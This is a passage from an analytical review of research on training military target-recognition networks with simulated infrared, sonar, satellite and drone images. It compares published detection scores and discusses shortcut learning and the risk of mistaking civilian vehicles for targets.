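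Those claims mostly concern design, where engineers want to know how visible a new vehicle or ship will be to an enemy, so they are weak evidence that the Army trains recognition software on MuSES images. ThermoAnalytics publishes no detection scores on real images alongside these claims. Its summary of *Automatic detection and identification of ground vehicles with YOLO-based deep learning*, a paper by Klein, Edel and colleagues, describes detectors trained on MuSES images but also gives no results on real images.

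Teledyne FLIR, which makes infrared cameras, publishes one set of numbers for its rival product, AIMMGen. According to Teledyne FLIR OEM's *Using Synthetic Data to Accelerate AI Perception Model Development for Object Detection*, the system has more than 20,000 target models and can produce millions of labelled visible and infrared images in days. The company added synthetic images to a training set of real images for detecting objects from the air.

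| Training images | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Real and synthetic | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

With 100 targets in view, the improved detector would find 52 instead of 48 and raise about 21 false alarms instead of 20. The gain is believable but small, and the company does not give the size of the test set. An earlier version of the text, published by Military Systems and Technology, called the test a "limited experiment". Teledyne FLIR also says that a classifier trained only on synthetic mid-wave images could identify specific types of vessel in several collections of real images. That would be much more impressive than the 0.42 from 2020, but the company gives no scores.

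*Deep Generative Modeling of Infrared Datasets for Aided Target Recognition*, a call for proposals from the US small-business research programme, SBIR, states that militarily significant infrared data do not exist in the necessary quantity and variety. In August 2021, the US Army's *Request for Information* invited suppliers to describe synthetic data for training target recognition "for use in Army systems", and asked how they had validated their data and how the government could confirm the results.

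The Army's Aviation & Missile Center and Lockheed Martin's missile division began a joint project in early 2020, according to an abstract published by the optics society SPIE. They trained networks on synthetic infrared images and tested them on the real DSIAC images, but the abstract gives no scores. Another SPIE abstract reports that real and synthetic infrared images together worked better than real ones alone for detecting and identifying objects. None of these sources identifies a fielded weapon whose recognition software was trained on simulated infrared images.

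## Simulated sonar echoes of mines and munitions

Cameras work only to a few metres in murky water and radar waves barely enter the sea, so navies search the seabed with sound. TNO, which also ran the rendered-vehicle experiments, trained networks on simulated echoes of two dummy munitions and tested them on real sonar recordings. A network given the echoes as images of the seabed did almost as well on real echoes as on simulated ones, but one given them as plots of frequency against angle did much worse.

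### Few mines and plenty of clutter

Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) works like SAR but uses pulses of sound sent out by a moving underwater vehicle. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so its wavelength at 300 kHz is 5 mm, and sonars at such frequencies can show details a few centimetres across. A mine on the seabed appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it. Below 30 kHz the wavelength exceeds 5 cm and the images are coarser, but the sound penetrates the seabed. Van Vossen, van de Sande and colleagues (2020) report in *Seabed Characterization with Multi-Band Interferometric Sonar* that low-frequency SAS can detect buried cables and munitions.

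In *Synthetic side-scan sonar data for detecting mine-like contacts*, Bouwman, Ecclestone and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why real images of mines are scarce. Navies encounter few mines, and usually only one at a time. Sonars have improved so much that older recordings are less useful for training. Information about current mines and sonars is also classified. Old munitions are more common, but a buried shell is hard to label because no camera can confirm what it is.

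Sonar images show far more clutter, such as rocks, debris and fishing gear, than mines or munitions. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) uses 500,000 real sonar image patches, and one of its evaluation sets has 159 pieces of clutter for every target. At that ratio, software that finds every target but also accepts 1 per cent of the clutter raises about 1.6 false alarms per target. Simpler detectors based only on the strength of the echo do far worse, producing an "impracticable number of false alarms" when searching for munitions, according to a project summary from SERDP-ESTCP, the American defence department's environmental research programmes.

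Developers have all the real seabed recordings they need and lack only recordings of targets, so inserting simulated targets into the seabed recordings is attractive.

### TNO's dummy munitions

Heslinga and colleagues used two aluminium cylinders as targets. The larger one (0.5 by 1 metre) has an internal structure and is filled with water. The smaller one (0.3 by 0.6 metres) is solid. TNO had recorded both during field trials of a low-frequency sonar designed to find objects buried in harbours.

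The team calculated how each cylinder would scatter sound and vibrate, and produced more than 1,000 simulated views. They varied the cylinder's heading, burial depth, seabed type (sand or mud) and the angle at which the sound arrived. They then inserted these echoes into measured sonar data and trained a small network to separate them from 400 to 500 pieces of real clutter. They tested the network on 72 measured views of the larger cylinder, 15 of the smaller one and 153 other pieces of clutter.

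The network was only slightly worse at separating measured cylinders from clutter than simulated ones when it used images of the seabed, but it was substantially worse when it used plots of frequency against angle. The team published the results as curves, without a summary score for either.

The good result with pictures also shows that the network did not rely on signs of simulation to identify munitions. It could have learned to do so, because every target in the training set was simulated and every piece of clutter was real, but it would then have rejected the measured cylinders, which had no such signs.

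The test is small, however. If the network found 90 per cent of the 87 measured targets, chance alone could move that figure by about six points either way, and by more if many of the views were similar. Even if the network raised no false alarms on the 153 pieces of clutter, its true false-alarm rate could still be 2 per cent, or 200 false alarms in a survey with 10,000 contacts. TNO also knew exactly how its dummies were built, as the makers of SAMPLE knew their vehicles. A shell that has rusted on the seabed for 80 years is much harder to model. The team did not train a network on measured targets for comparison, so the experiment shows how much performance dropped between tests but not how far it fell short of what training on real data would achieve.

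### Pictures of the seabed and charts of frequency

In a sonar image of the seabed, the brightness of each point represents the strength of the echo from that place. The image mainly shows where an object's surfaces are, and therefore its approximate size and shape.

The other display, called multi-aspect acoustic color, shows how strongly the object returns each frequency from each direction. When sound hits a metal object, the object resonates at frequencies that depend on its size, material and contents. Heslinga and colleagues note that these resonances can reveal what an object is made of. This could help distinguish a munition from a rock of the same shape.

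The resonances are also harder to simulate. A vibration travels along an aluminium bar at about 5,000 metres per second. In a 60 cm bar, it reaches the far end and returns in about 0.24 milliseconds, so the bar rings at about 4,200 Hz and its multiples. If the simulated vibration travels 3 per cent too fast, every resonance shifts up by 3 per cent, which is nearly 900 Hz for the seventh multiple. The same error would hardly change the picture, because the bar's surfaces would still be in the right place.

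The display also depends on the range of angles from which the sonar receives echoes as it passes. Turning a cylinder should mainly slide the pattern along the angle axis, but because that range is limited, the pattern itself also changes.

Heslinga and colleagues attribute the difference between the displays to noise. They consider the information in the pictures more robust because the target stood out more clearly from the noise. They did not test this explanation separately from errors in the simulated resonances, and both may have contributed. A single fidelity score for a simulator can be misleading, since the same simulated cylinders produced a small gap or a large one depending on which information the network received.

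Whether pictures are the better choice depends on the clutter. If the seabed is littered with pipes and gas bottles, a network that relies only on shape will probably mistake many of them for munitions. The test did not examine such lookalikes separately. Telling them apart from munitions may require the resonances, which transferred badly.

### Targets in four simulated seas

A sonar pulse changes as it travels through the water, as well as when it hits the target. The speed of sound varies with temperature, salinity and pressure, which bends the pulse's path, and the pulse also reflects off the surface and the seabed. One target can therefore return several overlapping echoes, in a pattern that differs from sea to sea.

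In a companion experiment reported in *Evaluation of a Machine Learning Approach for Underwater Target Classification*, Kuijf, van Heteren and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects long-range sonar, which searches for objects in the water several kilometres away. The water, seabed, targets and clutter were all simulated in both training and testing, so the results do not directly measure the gap between simulated and real sonar.

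The team simulated three kinds of shallow water and one of deep water, each with four types of sediment and five depths, for 80 environments in total. The targets were hollow steel spheres 10 metres across, and solid granite spheres of the same size served as clutter. The researchers trained classifiers in three ways: on other kinds of water only, on a small set from the test environment only, or on other kinds of water first and then on that small set. The table gives the AUROC for separating targets from clutter (1 is perfect) with the best type of classifier, a convolutional network.

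| Water in the test | Trained on other water only | Trained on matching environment only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, uniform sound speed | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Shallow, winter | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shallow, summer | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Deep | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Training on one matching environment worked better than training on 60 environments with other kinds of water. Kuijf and colleagues propose that a navy could measure local conditions, simulate targets in them and adjust its classifier before a search. In their experiment, the simulated training data matched the test conditions exactly. In practice, a navy would have to estimate the sediment and the sound speed, and the team did not test how much errors in those estimates would affect the classifier.

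Deep water was easier, which the team attributes to the timing of the echoes. For example, if the sonar is 25 metres below the surface and the target is 5 km away at a depth of 50 metres, sound reflected off the surface travels only half a metre farther than direct sound and arrives a third of a millisecond later. If the target is 1,000 metres deep, the delay is about 6.5 milliseconds, so the echoes are much easier to separate.

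Sufficiently varied training data can apparently replace local data when the new conditions lie between familiar ones. When Heslinga and colleagues left out one depth at a time instead of one kind of water, the network tested at 1,500 metres scored 0.94 without any data from that depth and 0.90 after training on some. It had already trained on data from 1,000 and 2,000 metres. Their conclusion that classifiers cannot generalise to environments missing from their training is therefore too strong.

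The experiment may also have allowed a classifier to separate the steel and granite spheres without using any difference between the materials. The steel spheres were at random depths, while the granite ones were always one metre above the seabed, so a classifier could often tell them apart by the timing of their echoes. Depth is a reasonable cue in a real sea, where rocks lie on the bottom, but it would fail for a submarine resting there.

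### Telling simulated echoes from measured ones

In the American study *Understanding Model Fidelity for Training Synthetic Aperture Sonar Image Classifiers*, Blanford and Williams tried to measure how accurate an acoustic simulation has to be. They trained 14 very small networks to tell simulated images from measured ones, and assumed that if a network could not tell them apart, a developer could use either kind for training. They did not test whether a network trained on simulated images could recognise a real target.

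The researchers made their measurements in air, where they could control every detail at much lower cost than under water. They moved a loudspeaker and four microphones along a five-metre track past seven plastic spheres on a flat board, then past a layer of plastic pellets that imitated a rough seabed. They recorded 32 scenes of each and simulated the same number. Because they had recorded the spheres and the background separately, they could combine simulated spheres with a measured background, or measured spheres with a simulated background.

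They converted each network's AUROC, *p*, into a fidelity score:

$$\alpha = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A network that can only guess whether data is simulated or real has an AUROC of 0.5, which gives α = 1. An AUROC of 0.9 gives α = 0.47, and 0.99 gives 0.08.

The networks almost perfectly identified which spheres on the flat board were simulated. The simulation treated the spheres as rigid and smooth, but real plastic is not perfectly rigid or smooth. When the researchers added the same measured background to the simulated and measured images, α rose for most networks, meaning the simulated spheres were harder to identify. Simulated backgrounds were easy to identify on their own, with most scores below 0.1, but harder when the image included a measured sphere. Blanford and Williams conclude that a less accurate model may be good enough when the scene is complex.

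This reading of the result is hopeful, because a measured background makes a simulated sphere harder to spot without making the sphere itself more accurate. A classifier trained on thousands of such spheres might still learn the error. But as the researchers acknowledge, images that a network can tell apart from real ones may still be useful for training. TNO's vehicle detectors worked well on real photographs even though they still separated them from rendered ones.

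The study also compared five versions of the simulated background, built from 32 to 512 reflecting points per metre. The researchers report that α tended to fall as they added points and interpret this as rising fidelity, but a lower α means lower fidelity on their own scale, so it is unclear whether the extra points helped. A follow-up, *Considerations for Modeling Backgrounds in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Blanford and Williams, 2025), reports that the texture and overall brightness of the background both matter, by amounts that depend on the network.

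### Lobster traps instead of mines

A related study by Park, Williams and colleagues, *Utility of Modeling and Simulation in Data-Starved Scenarios*, did test recognition on real sonar data. It used lobster traps as targets because the team's surveys contained hundreds of them. The team simulated traps on artificial seabeds and added noise, errors in the sonar's motion and a slightly wrong speed of sound.

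They also dented the simulated traps by up to 2 cm, since real ones get battered in use. The dents were visible in the sonar images but more obvious in a display of the echo's spatial frequencies, where they smeared the sharp lines of an undamaged trap, as in real data. As with TNO's cylinders, how much a simulation error mattered depended on how the researchers displayed the echo.

To test recognition, the team trained networks on 0 to 400 measured traps, either alone or with enough simulated traps to bring the total to 400. It then tested them on 345 other measured traps and on clutter from a survey site whose clutter was not used in training. The four sites together supplied 286,405 pieces of clutter.

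Networks trained on 400 measured traps always did best. For the larger networks, adding simulated traps to the few measured ones generally made the results worse. For the smaller networks, simulated traps tended to help only when there were about four measured traps or none. Simulation helped much less here than it did with photographs, where TNO's rendered vehicles still improved a detector trained on 24 real examples of each type.

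A likely reason is that all the clutter was measured, so a network could identify the simulated traps by their artificial look and then miss real ones. TNO's network avoided this shortcut. In a separate test, Park and colleagues found that networks could tell simulated traps from measured ones, and that hiding the trap reduced this ability more than hiding the seabed did. Inserting the traps into real seabed, as TNO did with its cylinders, would therefore remove only part of the problem.

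The comparison also somewhat favours measured traps. About 85 per cent of them came from one site, so the traps in training and in the test mostly lay on the same seabed.

### Larger networks and real mines

All of Park's networks were tiny, with at most 3,941 parameters. The smallest also averaged the image over blocks of ten by ten pixels, which blurs the details that distinguish simulated images from real ones. Its tolerance of simulated data may therefore come from the blurring rather than its size.

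This matters because much larger networks now do best on real sonar data. In September 2026, Moore and colleagues trained networks on data from two of three locations and tested them on the third, using each location as the test once. The table gives the average precision, from 0 to 100, of six of their networks.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| TinyCNN | under 1 million | 55.4 |
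| ResNet18 | 11 million | 57.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 23 million | 79.9 |
| ResNeXt-152 | 58 million | 89.5 |
| Swin-Tiny | 28 million | 73.3 |
| Swin-Base | 87 million | 84.7 |

Size alone did not determine the score, since a network with 303 million parameters scored only 67.1. The scores would be lower in a real survey, because the test had only about four pieces of clutter per target. Moore and colleagues used no simulated targets, so it is unknown whether networks of this size would exploit a simulator's faults more than Park's larger networks did.

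Their results do suggest simpler steps to try before simulation. Pretraining on everyday photographs improved every network design they tested, and worked better than pretraining on radar or ultrasound images. Zooming and rotating the real sonar images raised Swin-Base's score from 75.9 to 85.1. But the team had roughly 3,500 real targets at each location, and a navy facing a new type of mine has no comparable data.

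*Full-Scale Continuous Synthetic Sonar Data Generation with Markov Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that adding a variety of generated seabed backgrounds to the available real data improved target recognition.

There is less public evidence on real mines. Bouwman and colleagues trained a detector on synthetic images of several mine types and tested it on a published collection of real naval mines, but their abstract gives no score. *Syn2Real Domain Generalization for Underwater Mine-like Object Detection Using Side-Scan Sonar* (2024) describes generative models trained on 461 real images of cylindrical and conical dummies that the researchers placed in harbours and other sheltered water. To use that method, a navy would first have to obtain a mine, or a good copy of one, and record sonar images of it.

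## Rendered aircraft in satellite images

*RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020), the largest early public experiment on synthetic satellite images, trained aircraft detectors on images of simulated airports and tested them on real satellite photographs. A detector trained on the simulated images scored an mAP50 of 87 at finding aircraft, compared with 97 for one trained on real photographs. The simulation-trained detector did far worse when it also had to sort civil aircraft into three sizes. In a 2026 experiment with drone images, detectors trained on simulated images matched those trained on real ones, but the researchers had first recreated the test site in the simulator.

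### What changes when the camera looks down

A satellite views the ground from a narrow range of directions. WorldView-3, which took the real images in RarePlanes, pointed between 3 and 30 degrees from vertical. Directions within 30 degrees of vertical make up about 13 per cent of the sky, so a simulator has far fewer views to cover than for a camera on the ground, although the aircraft can still face any heading.

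Scale is nearly constant too. Each pixel covers 31 to 39 cm of ground, so a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is about 28 to 35 pixels wide. The time and place of a photograph also determine the sun's position.

Targets smaller than aircraft are harder to identify. In a WorldView-3 image, a seven-metre tank is only about 20 pixels long, which is enough to show little of the detail that distinguishes one type from another. The satellite also records colour in pixels four times as wide as those for brightness, and software merges the two. The tank's colour therefore comes from only about five pixels along its length, whereas a game engine computes the full colour of every pixel.

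Haze reduces contrast. Suppose a grey wing reflects 20 per cent of the sunlight and the tarmac under it reflects 10 per cent. If haze lets through 80 per cent of that light and adds a glow equal to 5 per cent of the sunlight, the satellite records 21 per cent for the wing and 13 per cent for the tarmac. The wing now looks 1.6 times as bright as the tarmac instead of twice. Suppliers correct for this, as Maxar did for the RarePlanes images, but the correction is an estimate. Snow and seasonal vegetation also change the background.

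Drones lose the advantage of a fixed scale, because they fly at many different heights.

### The simulated airports

CosmiQ Works and AI.Reverie made RarePlanes. CosmiQ Works is a laboratory of IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. AI.Reverie sold synthetic data, so it had an interest in a good result.

| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 253 satellite scenes | 50,000 rendered images |
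| Locations | 112 | 15 |
| Area | 2,142 km² | 9,331 km² |
| Labelled aircraft | 14,707 | 629,551 |

AI.Reverie's program used maps and overhead photographs of real airports to generate matching terminals and other buildings. It made the runways and surrounding ground from textured flat shapes. Unreal Engine then placed aircraft in the scene and varied the sunlight, time of day and viewing angle. The team divided the images equally among four weather conditions and five kinds of landscape, none of them desert or tropical.

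The synthetic set has 43 times as many aircraft as the real one, but it shows them at far fewer places.

### Finding aircraft and judging their size

Like the Korean team, Shermeyer and colleagues used the Faster R-CNN detector. They trained it in three ways and tested each version on real images. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training images | Finding aircraft: mAP | Finding aircraft: mAP50 | Finding and sizing: mAP | Finding and sizing: mAP50 |
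|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 54.9 | 87.0 | 35.9 | 59.1 |
| Synthetic, then about a tenth of the real images | 69.2 | 95.3 | 63.1 | 89.2 |
| Real only | 73.3 | 96.8 | 68.2 | 92.2 |

The detector trained only on synthetic images scored 10 points lower on mAP50 at finding aircraft, and 33 points lower when it also had to judge their size. Shermeyer and colleagues prefer mAP50 because they want to count aircraft, which doesn't require tight bounding boxes.

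Sorting civil aircraft into small, medium and large is much simpler than naming a type of fighter, because at a fixed scale it mostly requires measuring the wingspan. The dataset also labels military bombers, fighters, transports and trainers, along with features such as wing shape and number of engines, but the published tests use none of these labels. RarePlanes therefore provides almost no evidence about identifying aircraft, though it is good evidence about finding them.

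The shortfall was largest for small aircraft, at 39 points of average precision, compared with 25 for large ones. False alarms may explain part of the difference. The synthetic-trained detector mistook snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles for aircraft, and most of those are small. A likely cause of these errors is the simulation's simple ground, which gave the detector few examples of objects that merely resemble aircraft.

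The test also understates how much false alarms would matter in a real search, because the team kept only image tiles that contain at least one aircraft. Each tile covers a square about 160 metres wide, so searching 10,000 square kilometres means examining about 400,000 tiles, nearly all of them empty. If a detector raised one false alarm in every hundred empty tiles, an analyst would have about 4,000 to check, and the RarePlanes score would not reflect them.

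Bapst, Tran and colleagues had earlier found, in *Open set recognition of aircraft in aerial imagery using synthetic template models* (2017), that recognition software trained on synthetic data could tell real target aircraft from other objects. But they still needed some knowledge of the real target to calibrate the software's scores.

Another way to deal with clutter is to keep the real ground and simulate only the target. *Aircraft detection from satellite imagery using synthetic data* (2024), from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes 5,000 satellite images overlaid with 3D models of 31 aircraft types. McKechnie, Collins and Malof (2025) extended a similar method to 100 military targets, which they placed 100,000 times against varied backgrounds. This should give a detector more clutter to learn from, but it may also learn to recognize signs of pasting.

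### Adding a tenth of the real images

After training on synthetic images and then on about a tenth of the real ones, the detector came within 1.5 points of one trained on all the real images at finding aircraft, and within 3 points when it also classified them by size. Shermeyer and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images helped the detector learn the general appearance of aircraft, which greatly reduced the need for real images.

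The experiment can't confirm this, because the team did not train a detector on the tenth alone. That tenth probably held around a thousand labelled aircraft, far more than the two photographs per vehicle in TNO's smallest sets. A detector trained only on those aircraft might also have scored above 90 at finding aircraft, in which case the 45,000 synthetic training images would have contributed little. TNO's results with photographs suggest that the synthetic images helped, but less when there were more real examples.

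The team sampled the tenth from every training location. The real training images also had an advantage because they came from the same satellite as the test images and could show the same airfields on different dates. The scores therefore don't show how well any of these detectors would work at a new airfield or with a new sensor.

*Training Rare Object Detection in Satellite Imagery With Synthetic GAN* (2021) deals with a shortage closer to the one intelligence analysts face. Using six labelled examples of a target and synthetic images from a generative model, the method halved the number of images people had to review while keeping 95 per cent recall. This would save analysts work, but they would still have to review half a million images out of a million.

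### Physics-based simulation for national-security searches

To help analysts search millions of overhead images for national-security missions, researchers compared different mixtures of real and synthetic images, domain adaptation, and fine-tuning on real images. Physics-based simulation produced their best synthetic images, but these took a long time to make, and a gap remained between them and real images.

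Synthetic data usually improved results over training on real images alone, but adding more real images helped significantly more than adding a similar number of synthetic ones. The abstract gives no scores, so the size of either gain is unclear. Comparing similar numbers of images also leaves out differences in cost, since a simulator can produce thousands of labelled images once somebody has built the scene. The comparison doesn't help when the target is so rare that no more real images exist.

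The researchers saw more promise in images from generative models. These are less realistic, but a developer can make them quickly enough to train a detector, see where it fails, generate more pictures of those cases and train again. This depends on having enough real images to reveal the failures, because a detector tested only on generated pictures may score better each round without improving on real ones.

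Evidence on domain adaptation is mixed. A common method is CycleGAN, a network that learns from two unmatched sets of images to redraw those in one set in the style of the other. *IQT's Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1* describes a follow-up to RarePlanes that applied CycleGAN to the synthetic images to try to make them more useful for finding rare aircraft. Two companies that tested rendered objects on xView, a public collection of satellite images, considered CycleGAN the most critical of several steps that made synthetic data worthwhile. But the national-security researchers' attempts at adaptation introduced artefacts, and they still had to fine-tune on real images to gain anything.

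These findings can all be right. Redrawing an image can correct its colours and haze, but a network that invents texture can also blur or alter an object 20 pixels long without the developer noticing.

### A simulated copy of the test site

The most favourable recent result comes from a 2026 drone experiment that Hofmeijer and colleagues cite. The researchers photographed an area of about one by two kilometres from a drone and labelled the vehicles in 8,736 images. They also built a 3D model of real terrain, roads and buildings by photogrammetry, which works out shapes from overlapping photographs. They added 15 models of civilian vehicles in various colours, varied the weather, light and camera position, and rendered a training set of 4,659 images called UAV-SynthScene.

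The table gives mAP50 on real images for DINO, one of the six detectors tested. RGBT-Tiny is a separate collection of drone images that was not used for training. SkyScenes and UEMM-Air are older synthetic datasets.

| Training images | Whole test area | Vehicles cut off by the edge of the picture | RGBT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 87.9 | 56.3 | 97.1 |
| UAV-SynthScene | 87.9 | 73.0 | 96.5 |
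| SkyScenes | – | 56.9 | 76.5 |
| UEMM-Air | – | 50.8 | 65.0 |

In the test area, the detector trained on simulated images did as well as the one trained on 8,000 real images. It did much better on vehicles at the edge of the picture, because the researchers had deliberately rendered many such examples. This is one of the clearest benefits of simulation, since a drone pilot can't easily collect a balanced set of half-visible cars.

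However, the 3D model matched the area where the drone took the test photographs, so the synthetic-trained detector had in effect already been trained on the same streets and roofs. An army could do the same, without labeling the photographs, for a place its drones can already fly over, but not for a place it has never surveyed. The detectors also treated all vehicles as one class, so the experiment, like the easier half of RarePlanes, tested whether they could find objects but not whether they could identify them.

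The researchers tried to separate the effects of fidelity and variation. Replacing the copied site with generic 3D scenery lowered mAP50 by more than 22 points on average. Keeping the site but holding the light, weather and viewpoint constant lowered it by almost 10 points. TNO's experiment with rendered vehicles had suggested the opposite, that variation matters more than detailed models. The results are hard to compare because "fidelity" in the drone experiment included showing the right place, which even a realistic generic scene would not do.

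RGBT-Tiny is the better test of transfer because both the place and the camera were new. The detector trained on UAV-SynthScene scored 20 points more than the one trained on SkyScenes, so its success did not depend entirely on familiarity with the site. But the researchers used only one sequence from the collection, and the detector trained on real images scored 97 on it, which suggests that the sequence was easy. They report a similar pattern on VisDrone, a much more varied collection from 14 Chinese cities.

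### From public photographs to combat images

No similar result exists for a battlefield. Wu and colleagues trained tank detectors on synthetic images, and these averaged 17 on drone images from Ukraine. They also tested the detectors on 41 overhead photographs of tanks from public image collections, where the average was 32, compared with just under 20 on a sample of 41 combat images. The exact difference is uncertain with so few pictures, but the result suggests that testing on easily obtained real photographs can also overstate how well a detector will work in combat.

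Their experiments also show that more variation does not always help. Four detectors trained on the best of the three synthetic sets averaged 28.0 on the full 1,000 combat images. When Wu and colleagues replaced half of that set with an equal number of images from Arma 3, the average rose to 30.1, but with images from the academy's own simulator it fell to 24.8. Adding all the academy's images to the full set also lowered the average, to 25.3.

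The academy's pictures contained about seven small tanks each, whereas the combat images usually showed one or two large ones. Adding the academy's pictures made the training data more varied in a way the test did not require.

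## Errors that simulated training data introduces

To show that simulated training data introduces an error, researchers must find that a model trained on it makes the error more often than a similar model trained on real images. There is some evidence that simulated data makes models rely more on shortcuts, although measured radar images also contain strong shortcuts. There is less evidence that it increases false alarms on civilian vehicles, misplaced confidence, or failures that several systems share.

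### How a network learns a simulator's faults

If every tank in a rendered training set has smooth, evenly coloured armour and the bushes around it are rough, a network can find every tank by responding to smooth patches. Once it does this reliably, its training error is close to zero, so further training does little to make it learn the shape of the hull. In real photographs, it may miss a muddy tank and mistake a plastic sheet for a tank.

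Unnaturally clean outlines can have the same effect, and so can an empty landscape. If the simulated fields contain no boulders, sheds or farm machinery, the network can succeed by labeling any large, angular object as a target.

A simulation error does the most harm when it affects some labels more than others. If a renderer makes every surface equally smooth, smoothness does not help tell objects apart, so the network is unlikely to learn to use it. But when developers put simulated targets into real scenes, any trace of simulation distinguishes the targets from the background. This probably explains why training on simulated lobster traps often made Park's sonar networks worse.

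An army could create the same problem by accident if it has real images of its own vehicles but only simulated images of an opponent's. A network trained on both could learn to associate the look of a real image with friendly vehicles, and then label a real enemy tank as friendly.

Shaya measured a similar effect with real radar images taken at different elevations. He trained networks on images of 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees, but included 60-degree images for only 30 of them. At 60 degrees, the networks correctly identified 9 per cent of images of the ten missing types, compared with 22 per cent when no type had training images at that angle. They labelled about 90 per cent of the missing types' images as one of the other 30 types, whereas random guessing would have done so for 75 per cent. The networks had apparently learned to associate 60-degree images with the 30 types that had training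 images at that angle. Extending this result from viewing angle to realism is an inference, but the shortcut would work in the same way.

### Too little variation in fine detail

In *PASTA*, Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022) used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, to measure a fault that many rendered images share. Coarse patterns represent large areas of light and dark, and fine ones represent texture and sharp edges. The fine patterns varied less in strength in images from Grand Theft Auto V than in three collections of real street photographs. The team thinks rendering is the likely cause, since a road in a game has less texture than a real one.

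Their remedy, also called PASTA, changes the strength of each pattern at random but leaves its position alone, so objects keep their shapes. It multiplies each strength by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = (\alpha f)^k + \beta$$

where *f* is the fineness of the pattern, from 0 for the coarsest to 1 for the finest. With the team's settings (α = 3, *k* = 2, β = 0.25), σ is 0.25 for the coarsest patterns, 2.5 halfway up the scale and 9.25 for the finest.

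The researchers trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 10,000 game images and tested it on finding cars in real street photographs. The table gives mAP50 for two network sizes. RandAugment, a standard method, applies several random changes to each image.

| Changes to the game images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| Random brightness, contrast and colour | 51.5 | 52.2 |
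| RandAugment | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| PASTA | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| RandAugment and PASTA | 58.3 | 59.9 |

PASTA raised the smaller network's score by 17 points, but random changes to brightness and colour alone raised it by 12. Disturbing coarse and fine patterns equally gave a score only 3.4 points lower than PASTA did. The lack of fine variation therefore seems to explain a modest part of the failure. The detector must also have relied on other features of the game images that almost any random change disrupts. Even with the best combination, the larger network scored about 10 points below a detector trained on real photographs, which scored 70.4.

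These are civilian street scenes, and a radar simulator has different faults. But Kim and colleagues found that the ground in SAMPLE's simulated images has weaker speckle than in the real ones, and that adding noise to the simulated images improved recognition considerably. This is consistent with networks learning from fine detail that the simulation gets wrong.

### Late layers and a second explanation

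Ljungqvist and colleagues compared street-scene detectors trained on real images with ones trained on game images, and found most of the difference in the late layers of the network. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a few real photographs may correct this difference.

The scores from the same experiment raise a doubt about whether simulation itself is to blame. The table gives mAP50, rounded to whole numbers.

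| Training images | Tested on real streets | Tested on game streets |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 43 | 44 |
| Game | 12 | 89 |

On street images from a game, the detector trained on real images scored 45 points lower than the one trained on synthetic images. Each detector did badly on the kind of data the other was trained on, which might also happen with two collections of real photographs from different countries and cameras. Researchers would need to compare several real collections with several synthetic ones to separate the effect of simulation from the effect of changing datasets.

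### Shortcuts in measured radar images

Networks can learn shortcuts from measured data too. Each MSTAR vehicle stood on the same patch of ground in the training and test images, so Shaya's network could identify 73 per cent of the vehicles from the background alone. He notes that researchers had warned about this cue by 2005.

Networks trained on whole images use the ground, although networks can score well without it. Shaya cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the ground from the test images cut a trained network's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent. The unfamiliar blank background may have caused some of that fall.

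*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures this reliance in eight networks. It divides each MSTAR image into the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding clutter, then uses Shapley values, the averaging method behind SHAP, to calculate how much each region contributed to the network's score for the correct type. The table gives each region's share of the total contribution for four of the networks.

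| Network | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

Of the eight models, ConvNeXt-Tiny relied most on the clutter and was also the most accurate. The usual test therefore does not reveal the problem, because relying on clutter also works on the test images.

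The clutter is informative partly because the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differs between vehicle types, and the differences are similar in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues varied this ratio at random, the clutter contributed less. The larger networks still used the clutter, probably by recognising the texture of the ground.

Networks still rely on the background in newer and larger collections. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's network was right 63 per cent of the time with the vehicle blanked out, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. In new scenes, its accuracy from the background alone fell to 7 per cent. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than his ordinary network on both collections, although the two did about equally well on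 whole images. Training on more real radar data had, if anything, increased the reliance on the background, though he tried only one such model and one way of training it.

Simulation can avoid this shortcut. Camus and colleagues argue that full control over a simulated scene reduces such biases, and their training program places every vehicle in random clutter. To do the same with measured images, a developer would have to cut out the vehicles and paste them onto other backgrounds, which can leave traces of the editing.

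### Objects that nobody put in the scene

A simulated road scene contains only what a developer put there, so it may lack the tractors, delivery vans and pedestrians that a drone filming a real road would record incidentally. If every large vehicle in the training scenes is military, a network can learn to report any large vehicle as a target. If every simulated tank is intact and has a warm engine, the network has no examples showing that a burnt-out wreck is not a target.

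If the simulated images contain no people, a detector trained only on them may still find a tank but cannot warn an operator about civilians standing beside the tank.

Mital and colleagues found that adding simulated infrared images to real ones made their detector better overall but slightly increased some confusions between vehicles, including those between a civilian SUV and the BTR-70 troop carrier. Making the simulated SUV less shiny removed more than half of the confusions between these two. Their paper is inconsistent about which vehicle the detector mistook for the other, which matters because mistaking a civilian SUV for a troop carrier could get the SUV's occupants killed.

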